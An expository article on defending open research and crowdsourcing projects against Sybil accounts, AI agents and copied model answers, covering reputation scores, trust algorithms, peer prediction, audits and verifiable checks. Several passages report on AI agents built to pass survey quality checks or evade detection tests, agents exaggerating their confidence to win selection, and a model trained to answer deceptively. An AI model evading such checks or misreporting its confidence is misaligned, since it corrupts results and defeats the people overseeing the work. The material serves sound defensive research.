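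The network could instead let existing members vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs only five members to vouch for it, a party that gets five accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, a party with one weak computer can also present a different account to each group of five members. In a network of 100 honest members, that gets it 20 accounts.

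A research project usually has an organiser who can act as the trusted authority, so the problem isn't hopeless. But the organiser needs evidence from outside the accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covered 90 papers and found that about half either proposed some form of certification or described the problem without offering a solution.

### Why cheap names hurt honest newcomers

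When accounts are easy to replace, even a contributor who uses only one at a time can escape a bad record by opening a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past choices. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

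If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate all the time, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheat gains 1 point but loses 2 in the next round, so players can expect no net gain from cheating if they have at least a 50% chance of staying for another round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer.

The remedy is for veterans to treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have, in the paper's phrase, "paid their dues". This discourages players from changing names, but it also hurts honest newcomers. When a veteran cheats a newcomer who cooperates, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of the 2 they would earn if both cooperated.

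Other arrangements look better but are fragile. For example, everyone could agree to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats. No one would then have a reason to cheat, but a single malicious player or mistaken keystroke would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that if even a small share of players are malicious, or players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement allows much more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer.

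Reputation can still do some good when people can easily replace their accounts, because a good record is worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick point to the auction site eBay, where people worked hard to collect good comments and avoid bad ones, although anyone could discard a bad record by registering again with a new email address.

The same is true of the score above. Newcomers start at 0.5, so a contributor whose score falls below that does better to open a new account, and the project can't usefully punish anyone beyond that point. Giving newcomers no influence at first, as Space Warps did, protects the results but can waste honest work. It would also shut out unregistered volunteers, like many on Snapshot Serengeti, because they have no lasting record.

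### Can a project tell people from models?

A project that wants human judgments could try to exclude AI models. This would also make it harder to run many accounts, since a person has limited time. Veselovsky and colleagues were already studying crowd workers' use of language models in 2023, before today's agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI survey respondent that passed standard quality checks 99.8% of the time over 6,000 trials.

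This shows what an agent can do but not how many survey respondents are agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure that. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent with a simple prompt did. The researchers then used these tests on seven survey platforms:

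| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| Verified people, in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch MTurk | 41.0% |

A failure doesn't prove that a respondent is an agent, since people answering at home may paste text or look things up. On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents failed, and about five would have failed if all 200 had been honest people like those tested in person. The difference between the Prolific and in-person failure rates was not statistically significant. A project that excluded everyone who failed would probably lose some honest contributors.

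The tests could also miss agents. They caught all six that independent experts built without knowing the tests, but they never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey. Using that agent to collect the $1 paid to participants would lose money, because it cost $6.23 per survey.

In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) find this protection unconvincing because agents are quickly getting cheaper. It also doesn't protect against someone who wants to change the result and doesn't care about the fee. At $6.23 each, 200 false responses would cost about $1,250.

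These figures come from paid surveys, and unpaid volunteers have less reason to delegate their work to a model. The tests may also miss people who use a model to improve their own answers. Even if a person enters every label, ten people who ask the same model for advice may all repeat its mistake.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest looking at the whole group as well as at individuals. Agents running at scale are often near-identical copies, so responses become more alike as the agents' share grows, even if each response looks normal. In a labelling project, the clearest sign of this would be different accounts making the same mistakes on gold items, whose correct labels are already known.

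### What would make a second account expensive?

**Proof of personhood.** A trusted provider could give each person one credential without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick describe a version in which each person gets a single identifier per community, and encryption keeps it separate from their real name. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", where each person who shows up gets one online persona. Having to attend in person would make it hard for anyone to collect hundreds of them.

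But this would exclude people who can't travel to an event. Biometric checks don't require travel, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that every added check is more surveillance. They also warn that the people most likely to refuse include undocumented workers and political minorities, whom online research was especially good at reaching.

A credential also shows only that a person holds the account, not that they do the work. A project that welcomes agents could still use credentials to group them by owner, which would have reduced Moltbook's 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 owners. But owners who used the same model would still share its errors.

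**Invitations and endorsements** take little work to run, and a member may know things about a newcomer that no test would reveal. But a few bad members can admit many more, which is the weakness Douceur identified. A project can limit the damage by giving each member only a few invitations and recording who invited whom. If it catches one bad account, it can recheck the others that the same member invited. Invitations also exclude capable people who don't know anyone in the project, which is a problem for citizen science because it depends on strangers.

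**Deposits.** With a $10 deposit per account, opening 900 accounts ties up $9,000. Friedman and Resnick find that entry fees let a community trust newcomers from the start, but exclude people who would gain little from joining. Volunteers earn nothing, so even a small fee could deter many of them. A refundable deposit is fairer, but it deters bad work only if the project is likely to catch that work before returning the money.

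**Computation.** To solve a typical entry puzzle, the newcomer's computer must find an input that a scrambling function turns into an output ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while checking the answer takes a single calculation. If the puzzle takes an ordinary laptop ten minutes, one laptop could open about 1,000 accounts in a week, and 1,000 rented machines of the same speed could open 144,000 in a day. Making the puzzle harder would shut out honest people with old computers before it stopped a well-funded party. Puzzles can slow a flood of registrations, but they can't show that two accounts belong to different people.

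### When the model behind an account changes

Even if each account belongs to a different party, its past work may be a poor guide to its next contribution. Weidener and colleagues explain that an operator on ClawdLab, a research platform for AI agents, can move an agent to another model by changing an API key, the code that gives access to a model. The agent keeps its name and history.

The operator of the account with 98 good items and a score of 0.99 might switch to a cheaper model that is right 60% of the time. After 30 more items, 12 of them wrong, the account would have 116 good items and 12 bad ones. Its score would be 117/130, or 0.90, which is still high for a contributor that is now wrong 40% of the time. The score would take another 65 items to fall to 0.80.

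The score counts only checked items. If the project checks one item in ten, the account will have submitted about 300 items, 120 of them wrong, by the time its score falls to 0.90. The score falls even more slowly for an account with a longer record. An account that starts with 998 good items needs 330 more checked items to fall to 0.90.

The project can react faster by counting only recent work. If it scores the latest 50 checked items, an account with a perfect record falls below 0.90 after about 11 items from the worse model. But a short record is noisier. A contributor who is right 95% of the time would score below 0.90 about a tenth of the time by chance. A project could use the long record to decide how much to trust an account and the short one to decide when to check it more closely.

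The problem is worse when accounts are easy to create. Suppose the project reduces its checks on accounts that score at least 0.95. If the operator who switched models went back to the good one, the old account, now at 0.90, would need 130 good items in a row to reach 0.95 again, while a new account would need only 18.

### Saving up trust for one deception

A strategic contributor may do honest work until the project stops checking closely, then deceive it once, when there is most to gain. If the account with 98 good items submits one fabricated dataset and the project discovers it, the score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the formula gives fabricating a dataset the same weight as mislabelling an antelope.

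The project could give important items more weight. If the dataset counted as 100 ordinary items, the score would fall to 0.50. But that penalty comes too late to prevent the harm, and it doesn't deter someone who plans to abandon the account. AI agents also make it easy to build many good records at once, since one operator can run hundreds of honest-looking accounts, then misuse and abandon them one by one.

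A project is safer if it limits what a good record allows an account to do. Reliability on thousands of easy photographs justifies checking fewer of an account's easy photographs, but it doesn't justify accepting a dataset from that account unchecked. iSpot keeps a separate reputation for each group of species, and a project can similarly keep one for each level of stakes. It can also check every item that could change its conclusion, whoever submitted it.

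### What one copy reveals about the others

Accounts that share a model also share its errors, but a project can learn about them faster. Suppose 50 accounts all run the same version of a model, and an update lowers its accuracy to 60%. If each account already has 98 good items and the project scores them separately, it needs about 30 checks per account, or 1,500 in total, before all the scores fall to 0.90. If the project knows that the accounts share a version, it can pool the results, and 30 checks spread among them would find about 12 errors, which is a clear warning about all 50.

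If the project has already checked thousands of items from one version of a model, a new account running that version could start with some reputation. However, two agents running the same version may have different instructions and tools, so the project should group accounts by their whole setup where it can. A version's record is also better evidence of skill than of intentions, because an operator can instruct an accurate model to deceive.

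The project also has to find out which model an account really uses, since operators will be tempted to name the one with the best reputation. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing system in which each agent has a signed identity and a history of its model versions and training changes. Each entry in the history contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone can detect later alterations. For a closed model, a named person must vouch for the history and stake some of their reputation on it.

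Tamper-proof records don't help if the first entry is false, and Dogah acknowledges that an operator and someone who vouches dishonestly could invent a whole history. For open models, Traxia checks that the declared model is publicly listed, but a listing doesn't prove that the agent is running that model.

Traxia also uses the histories to stop agents with a shared lineage from reviewing each other's papers. This would prevent the most obvious duplication, but it would not prevent the errors that models from different companies share.

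### How trust spreads, and how cliques inflate it

In a large community, most members have never checked each other's work, but they could rely on the judgments of members they already trust. EigenTrust does this, and Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, call it a well-known reputation system for peer-to-peer networks.

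Each account divides one unit of trust among the accounts whose work it has found good. An account's overall trust is the sum of what it receives, weighted by each giver's overall trust. Since everyone's trust depends on everyone else's, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

A clique can exploit this. Suppose one party controls a group of accounts that has done some good work, so honest accounts give the group 10% of their trust each round. The group's members give all their trust to each other, so trust enters the group and never leaves. After ten rounds, the honest accounts have only 35% of their combined trust left, and eventually they have almost none.

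EigenTrust reduces the problem by giving a fixed share of all trust in each round to a few accounts that the operators trust in advance. If that share is 20% and the chosen accounts are honest, the group ends up with 29% of all trust. It would have 8% if its members distributed their trust as the honest accounts do, so they more than triple their influence by praising each other.

A group of accounts cannot raise its total trust just by adding more accounts, because that total depends on how much trust the group gets from outside. A thousand accounts that no outsider trusts will end up with none. But someone has to choose in advance which accounts to trust, so the system still needs the kind of authority that Douceur described.

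### What agent research communities have built and tested

Several projects described ways to organise research by AI agents in 2026, but most have little evidence so far that their protections work. Besides ClawdLab and Traxia, they include Beach.Science, an open forum from ClawdLab's developers, and the system in *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026), which is designed to keep permanent research records for small scientific communities.

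| Proposal | What existed when its developers described it | What they had tested |
|---|---|---|
| ClawdLab | A working platform | Their own agents, with no outside agents or attackers |
| Beach.Science | A prototype forum | A few early interactions |
| Symposium | A specification and working software | An invented example record |
| Traxia | A partial prototype | No results reported |
| Trust-weighted evaluators | A simulation | Four kinds of attack, but no growing number of Sybil identities |

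ClawdLab divides agents into labs and gives each agent one of five roles. Scouts review literature, research analysts run analyses, critics challenge finished work and synthesizers combine the results. The principal investigator directs the research and is the only agent in the lab that can start a vote. A strict majority then decides whether to accept the work.

Weidener and colleagues argue that these rules resist Sybil identities without having to detect them. Extra agents can do more literature reviews and analyses, but they can't get a false result accepted by voting for it, because the principal investigator must first check the work with outside tools. On this view, the remaining danger is a dishonest principal investigator, and public records of the evidence and votes would help others notice the dishonesty.

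The argument is stronger for preventing false approvals than for protecting good work. Since a majority decides, a party with enough accounts in a lab could vote to reject sound results. Any member can also delay the vote by filing a critique, which the lab must resolve first. An outside tool such as a protein-folding program can check a predicted structure, but no program can fully judge whether a literature review chose its sources fairly.

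Beach.Science has fewer rules. Any agent can post an idea or analysis, and roles are only suggestions. When Weidener and colleagues described it, the site listed 52 agents and 924 hypotheses. They planned to award computing credits for good contributions, judged partly by how often other agents discussed and cited them. A clique could inflate that measure by citing one another, much as it could inflate its members' trust scores in EigenTrust.

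Symposium keeps a permanent record in which every analysis, dataset and argument has a named publisher and a date. Nobody can alter an entry, so a correction is a new entry that refers to the old one. Authors must state the purpose of an argument, because evidence that justifies a cheap follow-up experiment may not justify a medical recommendation. Symposium has no built-in reputation scores for agents, and Pratt lets each community decide whether to add them.

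A permanent record helps most after something goes wrong. If a project learns that an agent's model changed in March, it can find everything the agent published since then and search for later work that cites it. A score of 0.90 would not show which results to recheck. But a permanent record doesn't show whether two names belong to the same party. That matters more in a project open to anyone than in a single lab, where people know who runs each agent.

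Weighting evaluators by trust is the only one of these proposals with measured results under attack. Tian and colleagues at the company DGrid AI studied networks in which independent computers run language models for users. Other computers, called evaluators, score the answers from 0 to 10, and the combined score helps determine how much each model earns. The researchers simulated 5,000 rounds with five evaluators, three of which scored each answer.

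Their trust rule raises an evaluator's weight when its score is within 5 points of the group's and lowers it otherwise. In the test without attackers, the evaluators differed from the group by only 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the rule would tend to raise everyone's weight, even that of an evaluator that tended to give better answers lower scores. Many weights can rise to the maximum this way, a fault Beskorovainyi also found in a production system for labelling products.

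In one attack, which resembles saving up trust, malicious evaluators score honestly most of the time and occasionally submit a very different score. With 80% of evaluators malicious, this changed the average payment by 2.2% when the network used trust weights or a plain average, and by 0.8% when it used the median. When the malicious evaluators lowered every score instead, payments fell by 52% with trust weights and 57% with the median. The median helps against occasional extreme scores, but not against a majority that pushes scores in one direction.

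The trust rule, like the Dawid-Skene model, measures evaluators against a consensus they help create, so a group that controls the consensus will look reliable. Tian and colleagues suggest adding occasional tasks with more dependable answers, which would serve the same purpose as gold items.

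## Can rewards make honest work the best strategy?

Rewards can make honest work the best strategy if the project checks some of the work against trusted answers. Rewards based only on agreement between contributors are much weaker, because copies of one AI model give the same answer even when it is wrong.

### What an audit has to cost a cheat

Suppose careful work on one label costs a contributor 6 cents in time or computing, and a guess costs nothing. Audits deter guessing if the penalty multiplied by the chance of catching a guess is more than the 6 cents saved. If the project checks 5% of labels and half of all guesses are wrong, it catches 2.5% of guesses, so the penalty must exceed $2.40.

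Careful contributors also make mistakes, so the penalty has to be larger. If they are wrong 20% of the time, the project penalises 1% of their labels and 2.5% of guesses. Careful work lowers the chance of a penalty by only 1.5 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed $4. Careful contributors will lose about 4 cents per label to mistakes, which the project has to make up in ordinary pay.

This calculation fails if the contributor can abandon the account. If a new account costs 50 cents and the old one holds nothing of value, no penalty can cost the contributor more than 50 cents. With a penalty that small, the project would have to check 40% of the labels to deter guessing. Instead, it can withhold pay until it has finished its checks. At 10 cents a label, a contributor waiting to be paid for 100 labels has $10 to lose.

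Rewarding honest work also becomes more expensive as AI assistants improve. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study workers who see an AI's answer and can either check it or just submit it. If the AI is wrong on 10% of items, checking raises a worker's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If checking an item costs the worker 6 cents, it is worthwhile only if a correct answer pays more than 60 cents. If the AI is wrong on 1% of items, a correct answer must pay more than $6. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary payment grows without limit as the AI improves, for any scheme that pays more for more accurate work. This includes schemes based on ordinary gold items, spot checks or agreement between workers.

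One proposed remedy is to show workers a deliberately wrong AI answer on a small share of items and pay a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus above $1.20 makes checking worthwhile however accurate the AI is. In simulations, this approach needed 70% to 80% less money than standard methods to reach the same statistical precision, but the simulated workers chose their effort by formula. The project must also control the AI that workers use. If workers use their own AI, the project can only look for real items that AI models tend to get wrong, and those items may not be typical of the rest.

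### Paying contributors when nobody knows the answer

Peer prediction rewards contributors by comparing their reports with one another's when the truth is unknown. Simply paying them to agree doesn't work. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which only 5% of messages are toxic. A contributor who always answers "not toxic" may earn more than one who reads the messages.

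Under the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of people say yes and everyone predicted 25%, each yes scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each no scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

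Rewarding surprisingly common answers favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who holds an opinion will usually expect it to be more common than other people do. Their honest answer therefore seems to them the most likely to be surprisingly common.

Prelec proved that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in a large enough population, so nobody can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. But there can be other equilibria. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) shows that a group answering yes-or-no questions earns just as much if everyone reverses their answers. Prelec's method also elicits what people believe, which may be false.

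### The multi-task rule

If contributors answer many questions, the project doesn't need their predictions. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a rule for yes-or-no tasks that accounts for how often two contributors would agree by chance. In a simple version, the project picks one item that both contributors labelled and two different items, one labelled by each contributor. They earn 1 point if they agree on the shared item and lose 1 point if they gave the same answer to the two different items.

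Suppose yes and no are equally common, and careful contributors are right 80% of the time, independently of each other. Two of them agree on a shared item if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. They give the same answer to different items 50% of the time, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Pair of contributors | Agree on the shared item | Same answer on different items | Average score |
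|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One careful, one always says yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One careful, one copies a model that is right 70% of the time | 62% | 50% | 0.12 |
| One careful, one copies a model that is right 90% of the time | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Both copy the same model | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is strongly truthful, meaning that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other except the one where everyone reverses their answers. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the proof assumes there are two possible answers and every pair of contributors tends to see the same thing.

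*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to any number of answers. Its version, correlated agreement, counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than by chance. This version has a weaker guarantee, called informed truthfulness. No other equilibrium earns a higher reward than honesty, and honesty earns strictly more than answering without looking at the item, but some less informative strategies may earn just as much.

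Volunteers often confuse Grant's and Thomson's gazelles, so a scoring rule may count one volunteer's "Grant's" as agreeing with another's "Thomson's". *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition for honesty to earn a strictly higher reward: each possible answer must agree with a different set of answers. If "Grant's" and "Thomson's" agree with the same set, a volunteer earns nothing extra for telling the two gazelles apart.

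All these proofs assume that contributors' only information about an item comes from examining it themselves. An outside model is a second source, and two contributors who both copy it earn 0.50 even if the model is no better than a coin toss. Neither has a reason to stop, because a careful contributor paired with a copier earns much less. If the model is more accurate than the contributors, copying earns more than careful work even when everyone else is careful.

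People who cheat have to find a common signal to copy, but agents running the same model already have one. They can earn the highest score while each honestly gives its best answer. Different models also score higher when they share errors. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4, agree on 81% of items and score 0.31. The rule therefore rewards them more than two independent contributors of the same accuracy, although their answers are less useful to the project.

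### Why simple spot checks can be better

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) identified this problem before language models made it common. Its main example is students grading one another's essays. Students can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and if they all grade on those alone, their grades can agree very well.

There is a proof that no peer-prediction method can always stop contributors from benefiting by judging something easier than quality, if the method has only their reports and no advance knowledge of how their observations are related. When students grade an essay, such a method can't distinguish agreement about its quality from agreement about its length. If the pattern of agreement is the same, so is the reward, and grading by length takes less work.

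Gao and colleagues found that spot checks alone can need less expert time than spot checks combined with peer prediction. In both schemes, the project compares some reports with a trusted grader's and pays contributors when they agree. For the remaining reports, the combined scheme uses peer prediction, and the other pays everyone the same amount.

Suppose a project uses the multi-task rule, each point is worth $1, careful work costs 6 cents per item, and the free signal is unrelated to the truth. If the trusted grader is always right, a careful contributor earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 points, or 30 cents, on a checked item, and a copier earns nothing. If unchecked work earns a fixed payment, careful work pays better than copying once the project checks more than 20% of items, because 0.20 × 30 cents equals the 6-cent cost of careful work.

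If the project uses peer prediction to pay for unchecked items, copiers earn 50 cents on each one, while careful contributors earn 18 cents. The project has to check about 61% of items before a group of careful contributors earns more than a group of copiers. It has to check 70% to persuade one contributor to be careful while the rest keep copying.

Peer prediction can sustain honesty without any checks if everyone starts out honest. In this example, each careful contributor earns 18 cents for 6 cents of work, and a contributor who copies the useless signal while the others work carefully earns nothing. Spot checks give a stronger guarantee, that careful work pays best whatever the others do. The choice between them depends on whether a project's contributors are likely to settle on a shared shortcut. Gao and colleagues cite some experiments in which people reported truthfully and another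 in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

The comparison counts only checks and treats rewards as free, which suits grades or badges better than money. It also assumes that the trusted grader can judge the work. Newer methods still have the problem of shared shortcuts. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes a peer-prediction method for rankings, but its guarantee excludes cases where people can coordinate on something like the authors' institutions.

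### Paying only for what a model would not say

If the project knows which model contributors might copy, it can remove the reward for copying. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the project runs that model on the same items, groups the items by the model's answer, and applies correlated agreement within each group. In the group where the model's answer is yes, copiers always answer yes, so they agree just as often on different items as on the same one and earn nothing.

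Careful contributors still earn something, because they notice some of the model's mistakes. If the model is right 70% of the time, a careful contributor says yes to 62% of the items in the yes group. Two careful contributors give the same answer 68% of the time on the same item and 53% of the time on different items in that group, so they earn 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives only 0.03. Careful work therefore earns less as models improve, as in the schemes Yin and colleagues studied.

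Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ratings of 3,459 social media comments and on preferences between 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. They replaced up to 20% of the real workers with simulated workers who copied GPT-4, and others with simulated workers who answered randomly or mostly gave the most common label. They then measured how often a real worker scored higher than a simulated one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

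On the chatbot preferences, the new method ranked the real worker higher 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement and 68% for the Dawid-Skene model. On the three sets of comment ratings, it scored 85% to 94%, only one or two points better than correlated agreement. The method worked reliably when the project used the same model as the cheats, but less reliably when it used a different one. If the project doesn't know which model the cheats use, Zhang and colleagues suggest testing several and keeping each worker's lowest score.

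The method is meant for tasks where human judgment is the standard. In a project that accepts AI agents, it would also give a low score to an honest agent whose answers match those of the project's model, even if the answers were correct. A contributor who works carefully and then mixes in the model's answers can still gain, because two runs of the same model share errors that a third run doesn't fully reveal.

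### Peer prediction as a way to train models

Researchers have also used peer prediction to test and train language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), a separate model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant gets a higher reward if its answer helps the expert predict the first participant's answer.

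In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a small expert can't solve the problem itself, so it depends more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored honest answers above deceptive ones on 79% of questions when the participants were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. When 7-billion-parameter models assessed copies of themselves, the figure was 53% for Mistral and 74% for Qwen.

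The method can also reward deception when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert was less prone to this, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theory behind the method does not cover collusion.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to change its answers to please users. For each question, they sampled 64 responses from the model and scored each one against the rest. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

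The evidence that the truth serum itself caused this is weaker. Three of the five models tested changed little on this test, and two training runs each produced a model that gave the same answer to every question. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full score, which the paper's theory can't explain. Since all 64 responses come from one model, the method can also encourage that model to state a false belief more consistently.

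### Does payment suit volunteers and agents?

Unpaid volunteers who get bored can close the browser, which takes less effort than guessing. Payment would give people who don't care about the project a reason to submit guesses, so the project would need audits to catch them.

An AI agent has no use for money unless its training or instructions make it act as if it does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) tested this by telling agents that their "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. Across 60 tasks, including scheduling and answering questions about documents, the success rate with this message was 3.3 points lower in one setting and unchanged in another. The drop was not statistically significant, though a test this small could miss a modest effect.

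Agents do respond to some stated rewards. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had six agents report their confidence in their work on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt rewarded agents for being among the two selected, they raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.22. One likely reason for the different results is that an agent can easily report a higher number, but it can't solve a harder problem just because a prompt offers a bonus.

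Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the exaggeration to 0.07, but about half of the eligible agents still exaggerated enough to cross the selection cutoff. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration is barely penalized and may still win selection. Zhou and colleagues solved this by deducting the value of being selected from the agent's reward and scoring its confidence against randomly audited results. When agents could also see the expected reward for each possible report, only 2% crossed the cutoff. However, this requires knowing what selection is worth to the agent, including any benefit from outside the project.

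Clearer instructions may be a cheaper remedy. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that often failed to share information although they lost nothing by sharing. It tested explicit instructions on when to request and send information, hiding the other agents' earnings, and paying for sharing. Hiding earnings helped smaller models substantially, while payment led some models to send unrequested information.

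Money can still influence the operator, who chooses the model and pays for its computing. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) show in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that an operator switches models once their share of the reward passes a threshold. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per task and is right 70% of the time, and another costs 5 cents and is right 90% of the time. The better model costs 4 cents more and adds 20 percentage points of accuracy, so the operator will choose it if each correct answer pays more than 20 cents.

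Rewards work for operators who want to earn money from the task. If an operator stands to gain more from a false result than the project can offer for a true one, the project has to rely on checking the work.

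## When can a project check the work and ignore who did it?

A project can ignore who did the work if it can check the result reliably and with much less effort than it took to produce. Some problems in mathematics and computing meet this condition, and AI agents run by strangers have already set records on them. Most of science meets it only in part, because the available check measures something narrower than what researchers want to know.

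### Checking by doing the work twice

In volunteer computing, people lend their computers to a science project. SETI@home, which searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, launched in May 1999 and had about a million active participants at its peak. Each computer received 107 seconds of data from a narrow band of frequencies and returned a list of possible signals. The project could check a list only by repeating the analysis.

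Some computers running SETI@home returned wrong results because they overheated or had faulty software, and some volunteers faked results to get credit. According to the project's own account, *SETI@home* (2025), the server sent each job to two computers and accepted the result if they agreed. If they disagreed, it sent the job to more computers, one at a time, until two results matched. Different processors round numbers differently, so the project allowed small discrepancies, such as 0.1 Hz in a signal's frequency or 1% in its power.

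Doing everything twice used half the computing power. The project therefore gradually exempted computers that had returned several verified results in a row, but still checked them at random. A computer that failed a check lost its exemption until it built a new record. This cut checking to a few percent of the computing power.

BOINC, the software that most volunteer computing projects use, applies the same method. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, explains that the software keeps a separate record for each program on each computer, because a machine can be reliable on its main processor and unreliable on its graphics card. BOINC repeats the work less often as the run of verified results gets longer. If a type of job nearly always has the same answer, such as testing whether a large number is prime, a cheat can return that answer every time. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also report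 intermediate values from the calculation, which a cheat can't guess.

Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, requires matching results from computers owned by at least two different volunteers, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). This stops a volunteer from confirming their own faked result, unless they have a second account. Replication doesn't catch a mistake that both computers make, such as one caused by a fault in the program they both run. SETI@home tested for such faults separately, by hiding artificial signals in noise and by checking that its software could detect the Voyager 1 spacecraft.

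False signals are also easier to catch than missed ones. SETI@home's scientists are pointing another telescope at their 200 best candidates, which should expose false ones. But if a computer failed to report a real signal and nobody repeated the job, nothing would draw attention to the mistake.

### Foldit and the energy score

Foldit is an online game in which players fold and design proteins. A program scores each design by estimating its energy, since a protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape. The estimate accounts for whether atoms collide, how electric charges interact and how the protein interacts with water. A player may spend days on a design, but the program can score it quickly no matter who made it.

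The score is only an estimate, so designs must still be tested in a laboratory. Players produced more than ten million models, and the game's developers made and tested 146 of the top designs. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that 56 of them, or 38%, folded well. The developers worked out the detailed structures of four, which closely matched the players' models. A project that accepted the top designs on their scores alone would have been wrong about most of them.

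Players can also fit a protein model to experimental data. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* found that they did so at least as well as trained crystallographers and the best automated methods. The data limit how much a model can differ from the real protein.

Checking is harder in Foldit's drug-design mode. *Drugit* describes ten rounds in which players proposed several thousand molecules that might bind to a human protein. Computer scores weren't enough to choose between them, so a panel of experts reviewed the proposals, and chemists made and tested a selection. One molecule bound to the protein as its designer had intended.

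### Proofs that a program can check

A program that checks proofs written in Lean gives a much stronger guarantee than an energy score. The Equational Theories Project used Lean to combine work from more than fifty people, many of whom didn't know each other, and from several kinds of software.

The Equational Theories Project studied operations that combine two things to give a third, as addition does with numbers. It listed 4,694 simple laws that an operation might obey and asked, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second. The project began in September 2024 and had answered all of these questions by 14 April 2025 (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, *The Equational Theories Project*, 2025).

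The game of rock, paper, scissors can answer one such question. Let the operation pick the winner of two moves, or return the move itself if both are the same. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so the operation obeys the commutative law. But grouping does matter:

- (rock, paper) gives paper, and paper against scissors gives scissors.
- (paper, scissors) gives scissors, and rock against scissors gives rock.

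The commutative law therefore doesn't imply the associative law, under which grouping makes no difference. Finding a counterexample can take a long search, but checking this one takes a few seconds.

Computers settled most of the questions in the same way. They tried every operation on up to four elements, and 524 of these operations refuted 96.3% of the false implications. Some of the rest were far harder to refute, and one refutation took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean, written by several contributors.

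The Equational Theories Project covered 22 million statements, too many for human moderators to review as they had in earlier online collaborations such as the Polymath projects. Anyone could claim a task and submit a proof. Software then checked the proof automatically, and maintainers reviewed the submission before adding it.

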